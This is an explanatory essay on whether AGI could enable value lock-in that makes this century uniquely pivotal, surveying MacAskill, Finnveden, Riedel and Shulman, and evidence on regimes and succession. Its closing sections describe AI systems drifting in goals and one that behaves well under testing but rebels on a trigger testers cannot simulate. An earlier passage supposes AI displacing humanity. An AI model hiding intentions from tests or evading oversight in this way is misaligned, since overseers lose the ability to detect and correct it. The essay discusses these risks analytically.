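# Value lock-in through artificial general intelligence as a reason to think this century is uniquely pivotal

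## What do "pivotal century" and "value lock-in" mean?

Value lock-in is a possible event after which, for millions of years or longer, everyone in power holds to a narrow set of values and is very unlikely to adopt others. No ruler, church or party has achieved this so far. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make it possible for the first time. If they are right, the decades before AGI might shape the future more than any others, which is what they mean by calling this century uniquely pivotal.

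The reasoning goes like this:

1. AGI would make it feasible to hold a set of values fixed for millions of years.
2. Once that is feasible, somebody with enough power will probably do it.
3. Which values end up fixed depends on choices that people make beforehand, and those choices could go more than one way.
4. Some of the people alive beforehand can see what is at stake and steer those choices.
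5. So people in the years just before lock-in have more influence over the long-run future than people at any other time.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) lists several pictures of the long-run future, each of which would make at least one of the argument's premises false. Humanity might be almost certain to die out within a million years. Intelligent life might spread through space and evolve to pursue only reproductive success. Moral reflection might eventually lead every civilisation to the same goal. If any of these is true, the outcome is more or less settled already, and choices made this century matter little to it. Or the future might always remain unpredictable, so that nobody at any date could foresee what intelligent beings will do over the following thousand years. The paper defends a different picture, in which a civilisation could keep many of its features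 stable for millions or trillions of years, and early events decide which of many possible forms it takes. It argues mainly that this is feasible, deals only briefly with whether anyone would want to do it, and says that the future may turn out not to depend very much on what happens now.

These ideas matter most to longtermists, who think we should judge actions mainly by their effects on the very long-run future. Civilisation might last for billions of years and settle other solar systems. If it does, almost all value lies in the future, and a few decades that fix civilisation's values would matter far out of proportion to their length.

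### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that we live during it. He had already claimed in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important ever. MacAskill (2020) points out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that Parfit asserted this in print without arguing for it. In a 2015 talk, Parfit did give one reason, that humanity remains easy to destroy until it has spread to other planets. He worried about survival and said little about whose values would govern the survivors.

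That other worry owes more to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a tyranny, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code whose followers favour one another until everyone has joined. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would form eventually, and that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might make it "perpetually stable". His 2014 book *Superintelligence* focused on the machine. In the scenario that MacAskill attributes to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI improves its own intelligence, uses the gain to improve it further, and within perhaps days or weeks surpasses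 the rest of humanity combined. What happens to every resource within reach then depends on the goals of the AI or of whoever controls it.

MacAskill named the Value Lock-In view in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he discussed it alongside the Time of Perils view. According to the Time of Perils view, extinction risk is unusually high now because people have the technology to destroy themselves but lack the wisdom to be sure they won't. If they get through this period, the risk will fall to a very low level. If the risk will instead be higher in some later century, that century might be the important one, and if it stays high forever, there is no long future to protect. For the present to be pivotal, people must also be able to reduce the risk. Similarly, lock-in makes the present special only if it is near and people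 can affect how it turns out.

The post also contains a more general version, which MacAskill credits to Carl Shulman, in which the pivotal moment comes when one generation learns to engineer the motives and values of the next, through AI or perhaps through genetic engineering or advanced brainwashing. This version doesn't require AI to surpass humans within weeks. Later work has tended toward this view. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume only roughly human-level AI, because they think superintelligence makes no important difference to their case.

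MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) brought the idea to general readers. It uses the image of molten glass, which can take many shapes while hot but sets as it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a review on the blog Crooked Timber, calls the historical claim behind this image, "early plasticity, later rigidity", contentious. MacAskill takes lock-in seriously, but in the 2020 chapter he concludes that the present is quite unlikely to be the most influential time ever, partly because any one century out of so many has a very low starting probability.

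### Pivotal and influential

A time is pivotal if events during it settle much of the long-run future, whether or not the people alive know how to steer them. MacAskill defines influentialness, by contrast, as how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at a given time rather than investing it. The hinge of history hypothesis is that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. In MacAskill's stricter version, now is the single most influential time.

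He distinguishes the two with the example of a hunter-gatherer who had a chance to shape the entire future of the human race but could not have known it. That person lived at a pivotal time but was not especially influential, because they could not have turned extra resources into large amounts of expected good.

The definition concerns the good that someone *could* do, whether or not they do it. A person who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics but chose not to, counts as highly influential despite changing nothing. The definition also concerns what one unit of resources can do, which may have little to do with how eventful the period was. In the 2019 post, MacAskill says that more of importance may have happened in the 20th century than in the 17th, but that a single altruist might have achieved more in the 17th, when the world had a fifth as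 many people.

A calculation in MacAskill's chapter shows how ignorance lowers influentialness. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of finding the right use for a unit of resources, which is worth 1 if they get it right and 0 if they don't. A later, better-informed person would have an 80% chance. The expected values are 0.6 and 0.8, so the first person should pass the resources on, even at a loss of up to 0.2. A century can therefore be pivotal and still be a worse time to act than a quieter century whose people know more about ethics and the consequences of their actions.

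The first three premises of the lock-in argument, even if true, show only that the years before lock-in are pivotal. The claim about influence depends on the fourth, that people can see what is coming and do something useful about it. People writing about AGI tend to neglect that premise, perhaps because they, unlike the hunter-gatherer, know that the decision is momentous. But they may still not know which option is better.

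*The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022), a reply to MacAskill, argues that this definition leaves important ambiguities unresolved. MacAskill's own two texts differ on whose influence they consider. The post considers the average longtermist altruist of a period. The chapter considers particular people at particular times, because some people, such as a farmer in the rural Central African Republic, may have no access to the opportunities that make a time influential. On the chapter's approach, we can't say how influential this century is without specifying for whom.

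A century can also be important in a looser sense. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a blog post about his own series of essays on the subject, Karnofsky argues that even if lock-in were impossible, this could still be the last chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans to one run by something very unlike them. He thinks most of his case survives on that basis, and he may be right. But the stronger claim about influence requires that people today can reliably influence the far future, and they couldn't if the transition were followed by billions of years of unpredictable change.

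### Three definitions of lock-in

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes lock-in as the point when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". He sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, one without civilisation, or one with its civilisation intact but stuck in a terrible form.

Ord's definition does not specify for whom change must be almost impossible. An ageless ruler of the whole world might be able to rewrite any law without opposition, but be content and never do it. Judged by what the ruler *can* do, this society is wide open to change, yet its subjects cannot change it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman set Ord's definition aside because applying it requires first deciding who has which options. That is often difficult, especially when somebody has created the beings in question to dislike certain changes.

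They define lock-in by predictability. An important feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before and much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a real chance. They measure this uncertainty from the perspective of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one, and for whom only things like the weather or the exact DNA of future people remain random. Once such an observer could tell that the contented ruler will never change course, lock-in has happened, even if the ruler is free to do so. In value lock-in, the feature is the values of all powerful actors. It need not last until the end of time, only for at least millions of years, and it must make a substantial difference to how good the future is. A regime that ends a billion years from now on meeting aliens could therefore count.

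They admit that their definition has a drawback, which is that it counts both a dictator who freezes a rash first guess about the ideal society and a people who have reflected so long that they are unlikely to change their minds as locked in. Lock-in in this sense is therefore not bad in itself, and the authors think it might be good to make some things, such as basic human rights, very hard to lose.

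MacAskill prefers a broader notion. His essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) replies to the objection that the effects of present actions wash out, fading until they no longer change the long-run outcome. To meet the objection, he says, an effect must be something that might easily not have happened, must last in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and must predictably change the expected value of the future. He agrees that a ruler who could change course but won't is a central case of lock-in, and he calls the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best he knows. But that definition refers to "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction, which are matters of degree, so he sees lock-in as the far end of a scale.

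If the ruler instead might well spend centuries reflecting, or give up power, many values could still prevail, and the sharp fall in uncertainty has not yet happened. MacAskill would still count the seizure of power as persistently path-dependent because it has raised the chances of a bad future, since dictators often want to entrench themselves and never have to hear an opposing argument.

The broader notion makes it easier to show that something lasting will happen this century, but it weakens the case that this century is unique, because persistently path-dependent events can happen many times. MacAskill thinks it is possible that the American founders will turn out to have had such an effect, if the United States leads the way to superintelligence and builds liberal values into the institutions that follow. In that case, 1787 could also be called pivotal. A near-total lock-in of the world's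 values, by contrast, would leave later generations little to decide, so the argument needs this stronger event to single out one period.

### What would count as making a difference

A lock-in gives people influence only if their choices could have changed its outcome. The degree to which earlier choices could have changed an outcome is called its contingency. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) breaks the value of any feature of the world into its significance (average value per unit of time) and its persistence (how long it lasts). Contingency determines how much of that value anyone can claim credit for. In an invented example, a constitution that improves the world by 1 unit a year for a million years is worth a million units. If the world would have had the same constitution for 90% of those years anyway, the people who introduced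 it added only 100,000 units.

In his 2022 review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that MacAskill's book conflates two very different processes. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and forbid any departure from them, or decentralised competition might, over a long time, make the fittest values the most common. Both could end in values that no longer change. In a takeover, those values depend on who wins, which is highly contingent. But if competition selects the same values from nearly any starting point, early choices hardly matter, and the century in which the process begins is not pivotal in any useful sense.

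The takeover route raises the technical problems of alignment and value drift. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Value drift is an unintended change over time in the goals of a person, an AI system or an institution. Anyone who hoped to fix values through machines would have to solve alignment and then prevent value drift for millions of years. The least certain part of the case for feasibility is whether machine-run institutions could prevent drift for that long.

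Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also count extinction as lock-in, since it removes nearly all uncertainty about humanity's future at once. But hardly anyone doubts that extinction would last, and people who think the effects of everything else fade over time usually make an exception for it. Extinction also doesn't require AGI, and proponents of the Time of Perils view can already cite nuclear weapons as a risk. People disagree about whether *values* could last as long, and that question depends on AGI.

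Human extinction and value lock-in overlap in one case. MacAskill notes that if AI systems displaced or killed humanity, they would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks this would be a loss for the long-run future is therefore judging that civilisation's values to be worse than those of the one it replaced.

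## Why have no values or regimes stayed fixed so far, and what would AGI change?

The claim that AGI would make value lock-in possible for the first time depends partly on why every regime so far has fallen or changed. If the causes are permanent, nobody should expect a regime to last a million years, but if AGI would remove them, the past is a poor guide. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where nobody can predict the ball's path while the wheel spins, yet the ball always settles in one slot. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but whether this one will end depends on what has caused it.

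The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), raises the same question about totalitarian states. He thinks the best one can say about them is that the main ones didn't last very long. But was that inherent or accidental? If it was inherent, totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk.

### Four causes of instability

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four things that have made states unstable: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technology that favours new values, and internal revolt. The list isn't meant to be complete, and the causes overlap. The paper uses it to argue that past instability is weak evidence against future stability.

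Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and Spanish conquistadors and their native allies ended the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also change a state without conquering it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation, but its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they could see that people in other countries were richer and happier.

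A world government would face no foreign threats. AGI would help remove such threats only indirectly, since several rival powers could each have AGI and continue to threaten one another. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that a world government would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted one. They add that it hasn't been technologically feasible for very long, so the lack of one so far is weak evidence against one forming later.

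New technology changes values by changing who gains influence and which ideas spread. Farming brought large groups of people together, which favoured hierarchy, and probably made people more willing to accept it. The printing press helped Protestantism to spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, the point at which people or machines have invented every major technology. It might end earlier if one coalition were so far ahead, and had so many loyal AI systems, that no invention could let a weaker group overtake it. Values might also matter less in competition, because AI systems might pursue any goal with equal skill, whereas people's values affect what they are good at.

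AGI would probably make this source of change stronger before making it weaker. Wars and shifts of power come largely from social processes and technical progress, and both would speed up once machines could think much faster than people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that biological humans might then see a great deal of turmoil in a single year. So the people who hold power when AGI arrives may lose it before the turmoil ends.

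Revolts succeed when soldiers, police or other essential supporters of the regime join them or stand aside, or when the rebels are strong enough to win anyway. AGI would most directly affect the regime's dependence on its supporters, because every dictator so far has needed many people to carry out orders, and those people could refuse. If AI systems aligned with the regime did all of that work, no human defection would threaten it. Rebels without inside help would then face a far stronger opponent, though such a regime might still be unable to defeat every revolt.

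80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also lists war, resistance and failed succession plans as the typical causes of collapse. People disagree most about succession, which also has the best evidence.

### Do regimes change because their rulers die?

The political scientist Myron Rush thought a succession crisis was the one certainty in any personal dictatorship. In *The Khrushchev Succession Problem*, he describes a cycle of stable rule followed by a crisis that ends in either a new settlement or the collapse of the system. The crisis also affects the years before it, because everyone knows it is coming.

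In his 2008 chapter *The totalitarian threat*, as *AGI and Lock-in* reports, Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. Stalin had a programme to extend his own life. According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan thinks there is an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if the programme had worked.

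Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagrees. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a statistical model he had fitted to a database of political leaders. It estimates a leader's hazard rate, which is the chance per year of losing power, given that the leader still holds it. Sandberg estimated how much of a dictator's hazard rate comes from ageing and removed that part. In the model, the average dictator, who rules for something like 12 years, would then last only about four years longer.

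Relatively few dictators die peacefully. Most lose power to ambitious people around them. A dictator's risk of being removed is high at first, falls as he gets rid of his competitors, and later rises slowly again, partly because of his age.

Stalin died in 1953, 65 years before the interview. For Caplan's 80% to be right, Stalin's risk of losing power over those years would have to be about a third of a percent a year. A dictator who faces a constant risk and rules for 16 years on average has a yearly risk of about 6%, and less than a 2% chance of lasting 65 years. But by 1953 Stalin had spent about a quarter of a century destroying his rivals, and Sandberg himself says a ruler in that position is safer than a newcomer. Caplan's 80% still looks too high, but it is a guess about one man, and records of mortal rulers can't test it.

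An average can also hide the case that matters most. If ending ageing let one dictator in a hundred rule for 400 extra years and the other ninety-nine gained nothing, the average reign would rise by four years. Sandberg's estimate is good evidence that ending ageing wouldn't preserve most dictatorships, but much weaker evidence about the rare ruler who is already secure in power. A lock-in would need only one such ruler, if he ruled the world.

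Sandberg and Caplan are also looking at different things. Sandberg's data record a loss of power when a like-minded deputy overthrows a dictator, even though the regime's values may not change. Caplan is interested in changes of ideology, which may be rarer than changes of ruler and may depend more on the ruler's death.

One contributor to Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* suggests that Stalin's and Mao's successors were milder because founding dictators eliminate anyone as ruthless as themselves, leaving only gentler people to succeed them. North Korea might be an exception because power there passes from father to son, although another contributor questions whether inheritance favours effective brutality. The historian Joseph Torigian gives less credit to any such pattern. In *A Hard Act to Follow* (2023), he argues that Khrushchev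 and Deng won power through intrigue, politicking and promises. In an interview, Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), he says that Chinese leaders under Mao and in the 1980s were trying to stay on good terms with a suspicious leader who kept changing his mind, rather than competing over policy platforms. If he is right, a ruler's death makes change possible, but whether a reformer comes next depends partly on luck.

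Economists have tested more directly whether individual rulers matter. Rulers often lose power because things are going badly, so a change after they leave may have nothing to do with them. But deaths from illness or accident come at more or less random times. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries and identified 57 who died in office in one of these ways. They compared economic growth in the five years before and after each death.

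Growth changed more after these deaths than it normally did. The effect disappeared when Jones and Olken repeated the test as if each leader had died five or six years earlier. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The figure is 2.1 points for autocrats, and they found no detectable effect in democracies. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards.

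Their model also shows when a death would make no difference. The variance of the change in growth across a death is

2σ²/T + 2θ²s²(1 − ρ)

where σ² is the ordinary yearly variation in growth, T is the number of years on each side of the death, θ is the effect of leader quality, s² is how much leaders vary in quality, and ρ is the correlation between a leader and the successor. If the successor is exactly like the predecessor, ρ is 1 and the second term vanishes. Only ordinary variation is left, however powerful the leader was.

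Across all 57 deaths, the average change in growth was close to zero, because some countries did better afterwards and others did worse. That fits Torigian's picture. But growth isn't a value, and a country can change its economic policy while its rulers keep the same ultimate aims. Jones and Olken also found no effect in autocracies with political parties, which suggests that an organisation can sometimes keep a policy going after a ruler dies, even without AI.

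### Turnover among scientists and citizens

The physicist Max Planck claimed that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with them. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this claim on 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared each scientist's subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists had survived.

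After a star scientist's death, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, newcomers had made up for the loss. They came mostly from other fields, drew on different earlier research, and wrote a disproportionate share of the most highly cited papers. They had apparently stayed out because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, not because the star controlled grants or journals. Fewer outsiders entered where the star's close collaborators still controlled access to funding or publication, so a dead scientist's allies can preserve some of their influence.

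An increase of 8.6% is much smaller than we would expect if a field stood still until somebody died. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier tests gave little support to the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. They caution against applying their results to sciences organised differently from biomedicine, and politics resembles biomedicine even less than those sciences do.

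The best evidence about the values of whole populations comes from surveys that question the same people repeatedly. In 1972 over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, dropped the question. Either people had changed their minds or people with different views had replaced them.

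Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of how a person answers the same question over time. In the active updating model, each answer is the previous answer plus the effect of new experiences:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t)

Any change becomes the starting point for the next answer, so it tends to last. In the settled dispositions model, a person has a fixed baseline U, and new experiences move the answer only temporarily:

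y(t) = U + v(t)

They tested both on 183 questions asked between 2006 and 2014, and the results fit settled dispositions better. Most apparent changes of mind were short-lived or were measurement errors. Lasting change was somewhat more common among the young and in public behaviour such as going to church. Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022) also attribute most change in literature to one generation succeeding another, in *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*.

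The surveys that Kiley and Vaisey used follow each person for only a few years, which may be too short to catch slow change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, makes this criticism of earlier work and uses longer-running data. Lersch finds strong evidence that people change lastingly over their lives, though these changes are smaller than the differences between people. Someone who lived for a thousand years would have time for many small changes, and surveys can't show whether these would add up or cancel out.

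Even if adults never changed their minds, ending death wouldn't by itself stop a society's values from changing. Suppose 40 of 100 adults support a law, but only 10% of those who come of age each year do. If two adults die each year and two newcomers replace them, support falls to about 26% after 30 years. If nobody dies but two newcomers still arrive each year, support falls to about 29%, or 46 of 160 adults. The difference is small because most of the change comes from the newcomers. Immortality would matter much more if the old kept their positions of power and their wealth, or if they could decide what the newcomers would believe.

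### What could replace turnover

MacAskill thinks AGI could lead to technologies that keep rulers alive and let them replace their officials with copies of themselves. Rulers might stop dying, either because medicine ends ageing or because they exist as software. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AGI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and copied himself until every member of the Politburo, the police and the army was a copy. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered.

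The copies matter more to this example than the long life does. If Sandberg is right that most dictators are brought down by the people around them, an unageing Stalin with human deputies would still be in danger. Replacing the deputies with copies of Stalin is meant to remove that danger, but each copy might want to rule in his place, and would share his suspicion of everyone near him. A thousand Stalins who agree about communism could still fight over which of them should be in charge. A dictator would do better with AI systems whose goal was to keep him in power, but building them requires a solution to alignment.

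Rulers who did accept death could instead design their successors. MacAskill expects that most of the beings people create after AGI will be AI systems, whose preferences their makers can choose, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their biological children's preferences. The population of a future dictatorship could then be designed to support the regime, which would hardly need surveillance. He thinks this more likely than the dictatorship people usually imagine, in which much of the population secretly hates the regime.

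This could also happen without a dictator. If moral progress depends partly on new people who grow up without their elders' convictions, a society that designed its children to share its present morality would lose that source of progress, perhaps without anyone intending it. Parents and governments have always tried to pass on their values, and the survey evidence suggests that what people learn when young tends to stick. But they have never been able to control the result precisely, which design might let them do.

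People might also edit their own values by changing their brains or, if they are digital, their code or neural weights (the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves). A religious zealot might choose to be certain of the faith forever, and a political extremist might make their beliefs permanent to prove their loyalty. MacAskill thinks social pressure could lead ordinary people to edit their values too, for instance to make themselves permanently incapable of accepting views their community finds abhorrent.

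The same technology would let people make themselves more open-minded, so it isn't obvious that self-editing would reduce change overall. MacAskill worries that it could, because some preferences are self-perpetuating. Someone who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher, and also to want to keep that preference, has no motive to undo the choice, while someone who chooses to be open-minded may later choose otherwise. Over a long enough time, more and more people could end up with preferences they will never revise. This matters for the long-run future mainly if those people also hold power for a very long time.

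Nobody can do any of these things today to a human mind.

### Religions and doctrines that have lasted without AGI

Some values have outlived many rulers. Confucius died in 479 BCE, and the Chinese state examined candidates for office on the Confucian classics until 1905. Buddhism is about as old as Confucianism. Many Christians still recite a creed that bishops drew up in the fourth century. These traditions survived invasions, revolts, new technology and the death of every earlier generation of followers, so human turnover doesn't wipe out all values.

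The texts often survived better than their original meaning, though. The medieval Church condemned lending at interest, but most churches now accept it. Christians have used the Bible both to defend slavery and to attack it. Confucian scholars reinterpreted their classics many times, and rulers chose the interpretations that suited them. This flexibility probably helped these traditions last, but it also means that their founders had limited control over what later followers would do.

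*AGI and Lock-in* argues that values and regimes have changed partly because writing carries so little information. The people who wrote the Bible have more influence today than people who lived before writing, but we can't find out what they would have thought about a new technology, because they didn't record enough of their views. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an emulation of a human brain, or an AGI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the people whose values it was meant to preserve. Later generations would then have much less room to reinterpret those values.

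Value lock-in requires a religion or doctrine to win over all the powerful people in the world, and none ever has. We also mostly remember the doctrines that lasted, so their success can look more predictable than it was. Confucius was one of many competing thinkers in his time, and an observer in 400 BCE would have had little reason to pick his school as the winner.

The difference in time is also enormous. If a tradition has a 1 in 2,500 chance of ending each year, it will last 2,500 years on average, but its chance of lasting a million years is practically zero. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 million, more than 500 times lower. Improving the methods religions already use, such as schooling, scripture and a trained priesthood, seems unlikely to reduce the risk that much. An institution would have to remove nearly every cause of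 change at once, including ones nobody has thought of.

Some people have already influenced others for thousands of years after their deaths. AGI might for the first time let somebody settle in detail, and everywhere at once, how people will apply a set of values to cases that haven't arisen yet. But the values themselves could be very old, and the founders of Christianity or Confucianism might then turn out to have had the kind of lasting effect that MacAskill thinks possible for the American founders.

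## Could machine-run institutions keep their goals unchanged?

Founders in the past could leave behind only texts and followers, and neither stopped later generations from changing the founders' goals. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution with AGI could store AI minds that hold its goals and copy them without error. It could also give every task its survival depends on to AI systems that share those goals, and check and replace the systems often enough that their goals never change. This part of the argument assumes that no rival, rebel or disaster interferes.

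In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines that after AGI, one country or alliance dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution in force forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It lets this AGI run the country, or builds all military and police robots to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights in several places in case it loses some. As the working AIs learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that their goals haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could consult the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton directly.

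He thinks two countries could also make a treaty binding indefinitely in much the same way, without either dominating the world. Each would have to verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty, and that would depend on future advances in reading an AI's goals from its neural weights.

### Goals stored as minds

Suppose a constitution guarantees every person one vote, and centuries later a digital person makes a thousand copies of herself the night before an election. The text doesn't specify how many votes she and her copies get, and whoever interprets it may well decide in their own favour, as rulers did with the Confucian classics.

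A stored mind could settle the case. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could use a huge amount of data about the founders to predict their views, even on cases nobody had discussed with them. The prediction might be wrong, and the founders may have had no view about digital people. But the same stored mind, run in the same way on the same facts, would give the same answer every time, which matters more for stability than whether the founders would have agreed.

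An emulation of a founder's brain would carry over human goals in great detail, but it would also carry over the founder's self-interest and a human tendency to change. The paper therefore describes AGI designed to keep an institution's goals unchanged as more promising, and predicts that it will arrive before brain emulation.

Many different goals could be stored like this. An institution might make sure people always decide things democratically, ban certain weapons, ensure that everyone reveres a particular religion, or do whatever some group of people would have wanted. The exceptions are values opposed to lock-in and values that require ways of making decisions that can't stay stable for long.

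### Copying a mind for a billion years

Computer memory sometimes fails, and over a billion years even rare failures add up. But because a bit is either 0 or 1, anyone with several copies can restore a damaged one exactly by comparing it with the others. A continuous quantity, such as a shade of grey in a photograph, has no fixed values to return to, so small errors build up each time it is copied.

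Suppose an institution keeps seventeen copies of every bit. Each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any year, the failures are independent, and once a year the institution resets all seventeen to whatever the majority says. For a bit to be lost, at least nine copies have to fail in the same year. There are 24,310 ways to choose nine copies out of seventeen, so the chance of this for one bit in one year is about

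24,310 × (1/1,000)⁹ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻²³

Storing a trillion bits for a billion years gives 10²¹ chances for an error. With seventeen copies, the expected number of errors is about 0.02, so there is a roughly 98% chance that no bit has changed. With fifteen copies we would expect about six errors, and with nineteen about 0.0001. Each extra pair of copies makes errors more than 250 times rarer, so a modest amount of extra storage can keep the data intact for far longer.

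A trillion bits is only 125 gigabytes, and a mind might need far more. In the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much redundancy would keep a petabyte, 8,000 times as much, safe for a billion years. Finnveden used an error rate for ordinary computer memory, which is far lower than 1 in 1,000 a year, and assumed daily repairs. Five copies of each bit would then give about a 99.99% chance of no errors. To guard against earthquakes and careless deletion, he added five separate sites, each with a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data and restored within a day if it did. The chance that at least one site always survives would be about 99.96%, and the whole system would require 25 times the original storage.

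Trammell worried that an institution using 96% of its storage for backups might lose out to less careful competitors. Finnveden replied that the institution would need this much backup only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers.

Both calculations depend on regular repair. If nobody compared the seventeen copies for a thousand years, most would fail before the first vote. Somebody also has to supply electricity and replace worn-out hardware for a billion years. The calculations therefore show only that an institution needn't lose its records if it survives, not that it will survive.

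These estimates depend even more on failures being independent. Suppose that once every ten million years, on average, a fault in the repair software corrupts every copy at once. Over a billion years that would happen about a hundred times, and a thousand copies would be no safer than seventeen. Keeping copies far apart protects them from a meteorite, but not from a fault they all share. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that large failures are rare and tend to be obvious, because they usually break something immediately, which gives the institution time to repair the damage from another site. That seems right for most accidents, but it is less certain for a subtle fault in software that every site runs.

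Errors can also occur while a mind is running. A similar remedy is to split the computation into small steps, perform each on several machines, and pass on the most common result. The hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion about doubles it.

Formation Research, a group that looks for ways to prevent harmful lock-in, agrees that institutions could preserve values this way, but says nobody has worked explicitly on the idea since the paper, so its agreement adds little independent evidence. However, the mathematics of error correction is much older than the paper, and engineers already use it in some especially important systems.

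### Why perfect storage is not enough

Error correction keeps a computer doing exactly what its program specifies, but an AGI that learns is a program that changes itself. It could read a book and start to value something new without any circuit failing, and redundant copies would then preserve the new values as reliably as the old ones. An institution could avoid this by never letting its AIs learn, but then they couldn't deal with a changing world.

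How serious the problem is depends on how people build AGI. If an AI kept its goals in a file separate from everything it learned, preserving the file would be enough to keep the goals unchanged, as Finnveden says in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*. Human values, by contrast, seem to be spread across many intuitions, rules of thumb and habits of thought, and a new experience can change any of these. If AGI turns out to be similar, nobody could be confident that its values would survive everything it learned.

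Even storing an AI's goals in a separate file might not keep them fixed in practice. "Protect every person" is short and easy to store, but the AI has to know what counts as a person, and it learns that from the world. If it later decides that digital copies are people, or that they aren't, its behaviour will change drastically even though the file stays the same.

That change might be drift, or it might be what the founders would have wanted once they knew about digital people. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes some ways to tell. A judgement is suspect if it plainly contradicts goals the founders stated clearly. It is also suspect if the original mind, after hearing a fair summary, is confident that the newer one has broken a rule the original never wanted broken, or if the result depends on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the AI heard the arguments. The paper admits that summaries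 can mislead, because a good decision often sounds terrible when the summary omits a crucial fact, so the original would have to be very sure before it overruled its successor.

### What it would take to prevent drift

The most thorough remedy is in MacAskill's plan. Whenever a decision matters a great deal, the institution starts a fresh copy of the stored mind, tells it what it needs to know and asks for its verdict. The copy has had no time to drift, but it knows nothing about what has happened since the mind was stored. After a million years, it might need a long education, and whoever designed that education could influence the verdict. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest starting many copies, briefing each one differently, and letting them discuss both the decision and the briefings. They think this would remove much of the arbitrariness that comes from the choice of briefing, though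 perhaps not all of it.

For routine work, an institution could keep its AIs' goals from drifting by frequently resetting them to a well-tested state, though they would lose whatever they had learned since the last reset. An AI guard or clerk might manage this way, but an AI engineer that forgot each day's work would never finish a difficult project. Long projects would need supervisors who know less about the work and so have had less chance to drift. They couldn't judge every step, but they might stop anything catastrophic. In research, a supervisor might have to approve every new design. One who knew too little would probably block good designs, but learning enough to judge them properly would expose the supervisor to the same influences as the researcher.

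The institution could also test its AIs in simulated emergencies. An AI that had drifted might behave well in tests and badly afterwards, but testers at least as capable as the AI should notice any clue it could use to recognize a test. But some situations are impossible to simulate. For example, an AI might plan to rebel only when it sees the factors of a particular enormous number. It could check the factors quickly, but the testers would have no practical way to find them. The testers could detect this plan only by reading the AI's intentions from its internal computations. *AGI and Lock-in* expects AGI itself to help with this, since many copies could each study a small part of the network, but it says there is significant uncertainty about how readable such systems will be.

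Voting among AIs helps when drift is random. If eleven AIs each have an independent 10% chance of judging a case wrongly, a majority will be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. But if they all share a flaw, they will be wrong together 10% of the time, and the vote adds nothing. Copies of the same AI are especially likely to share flaws.

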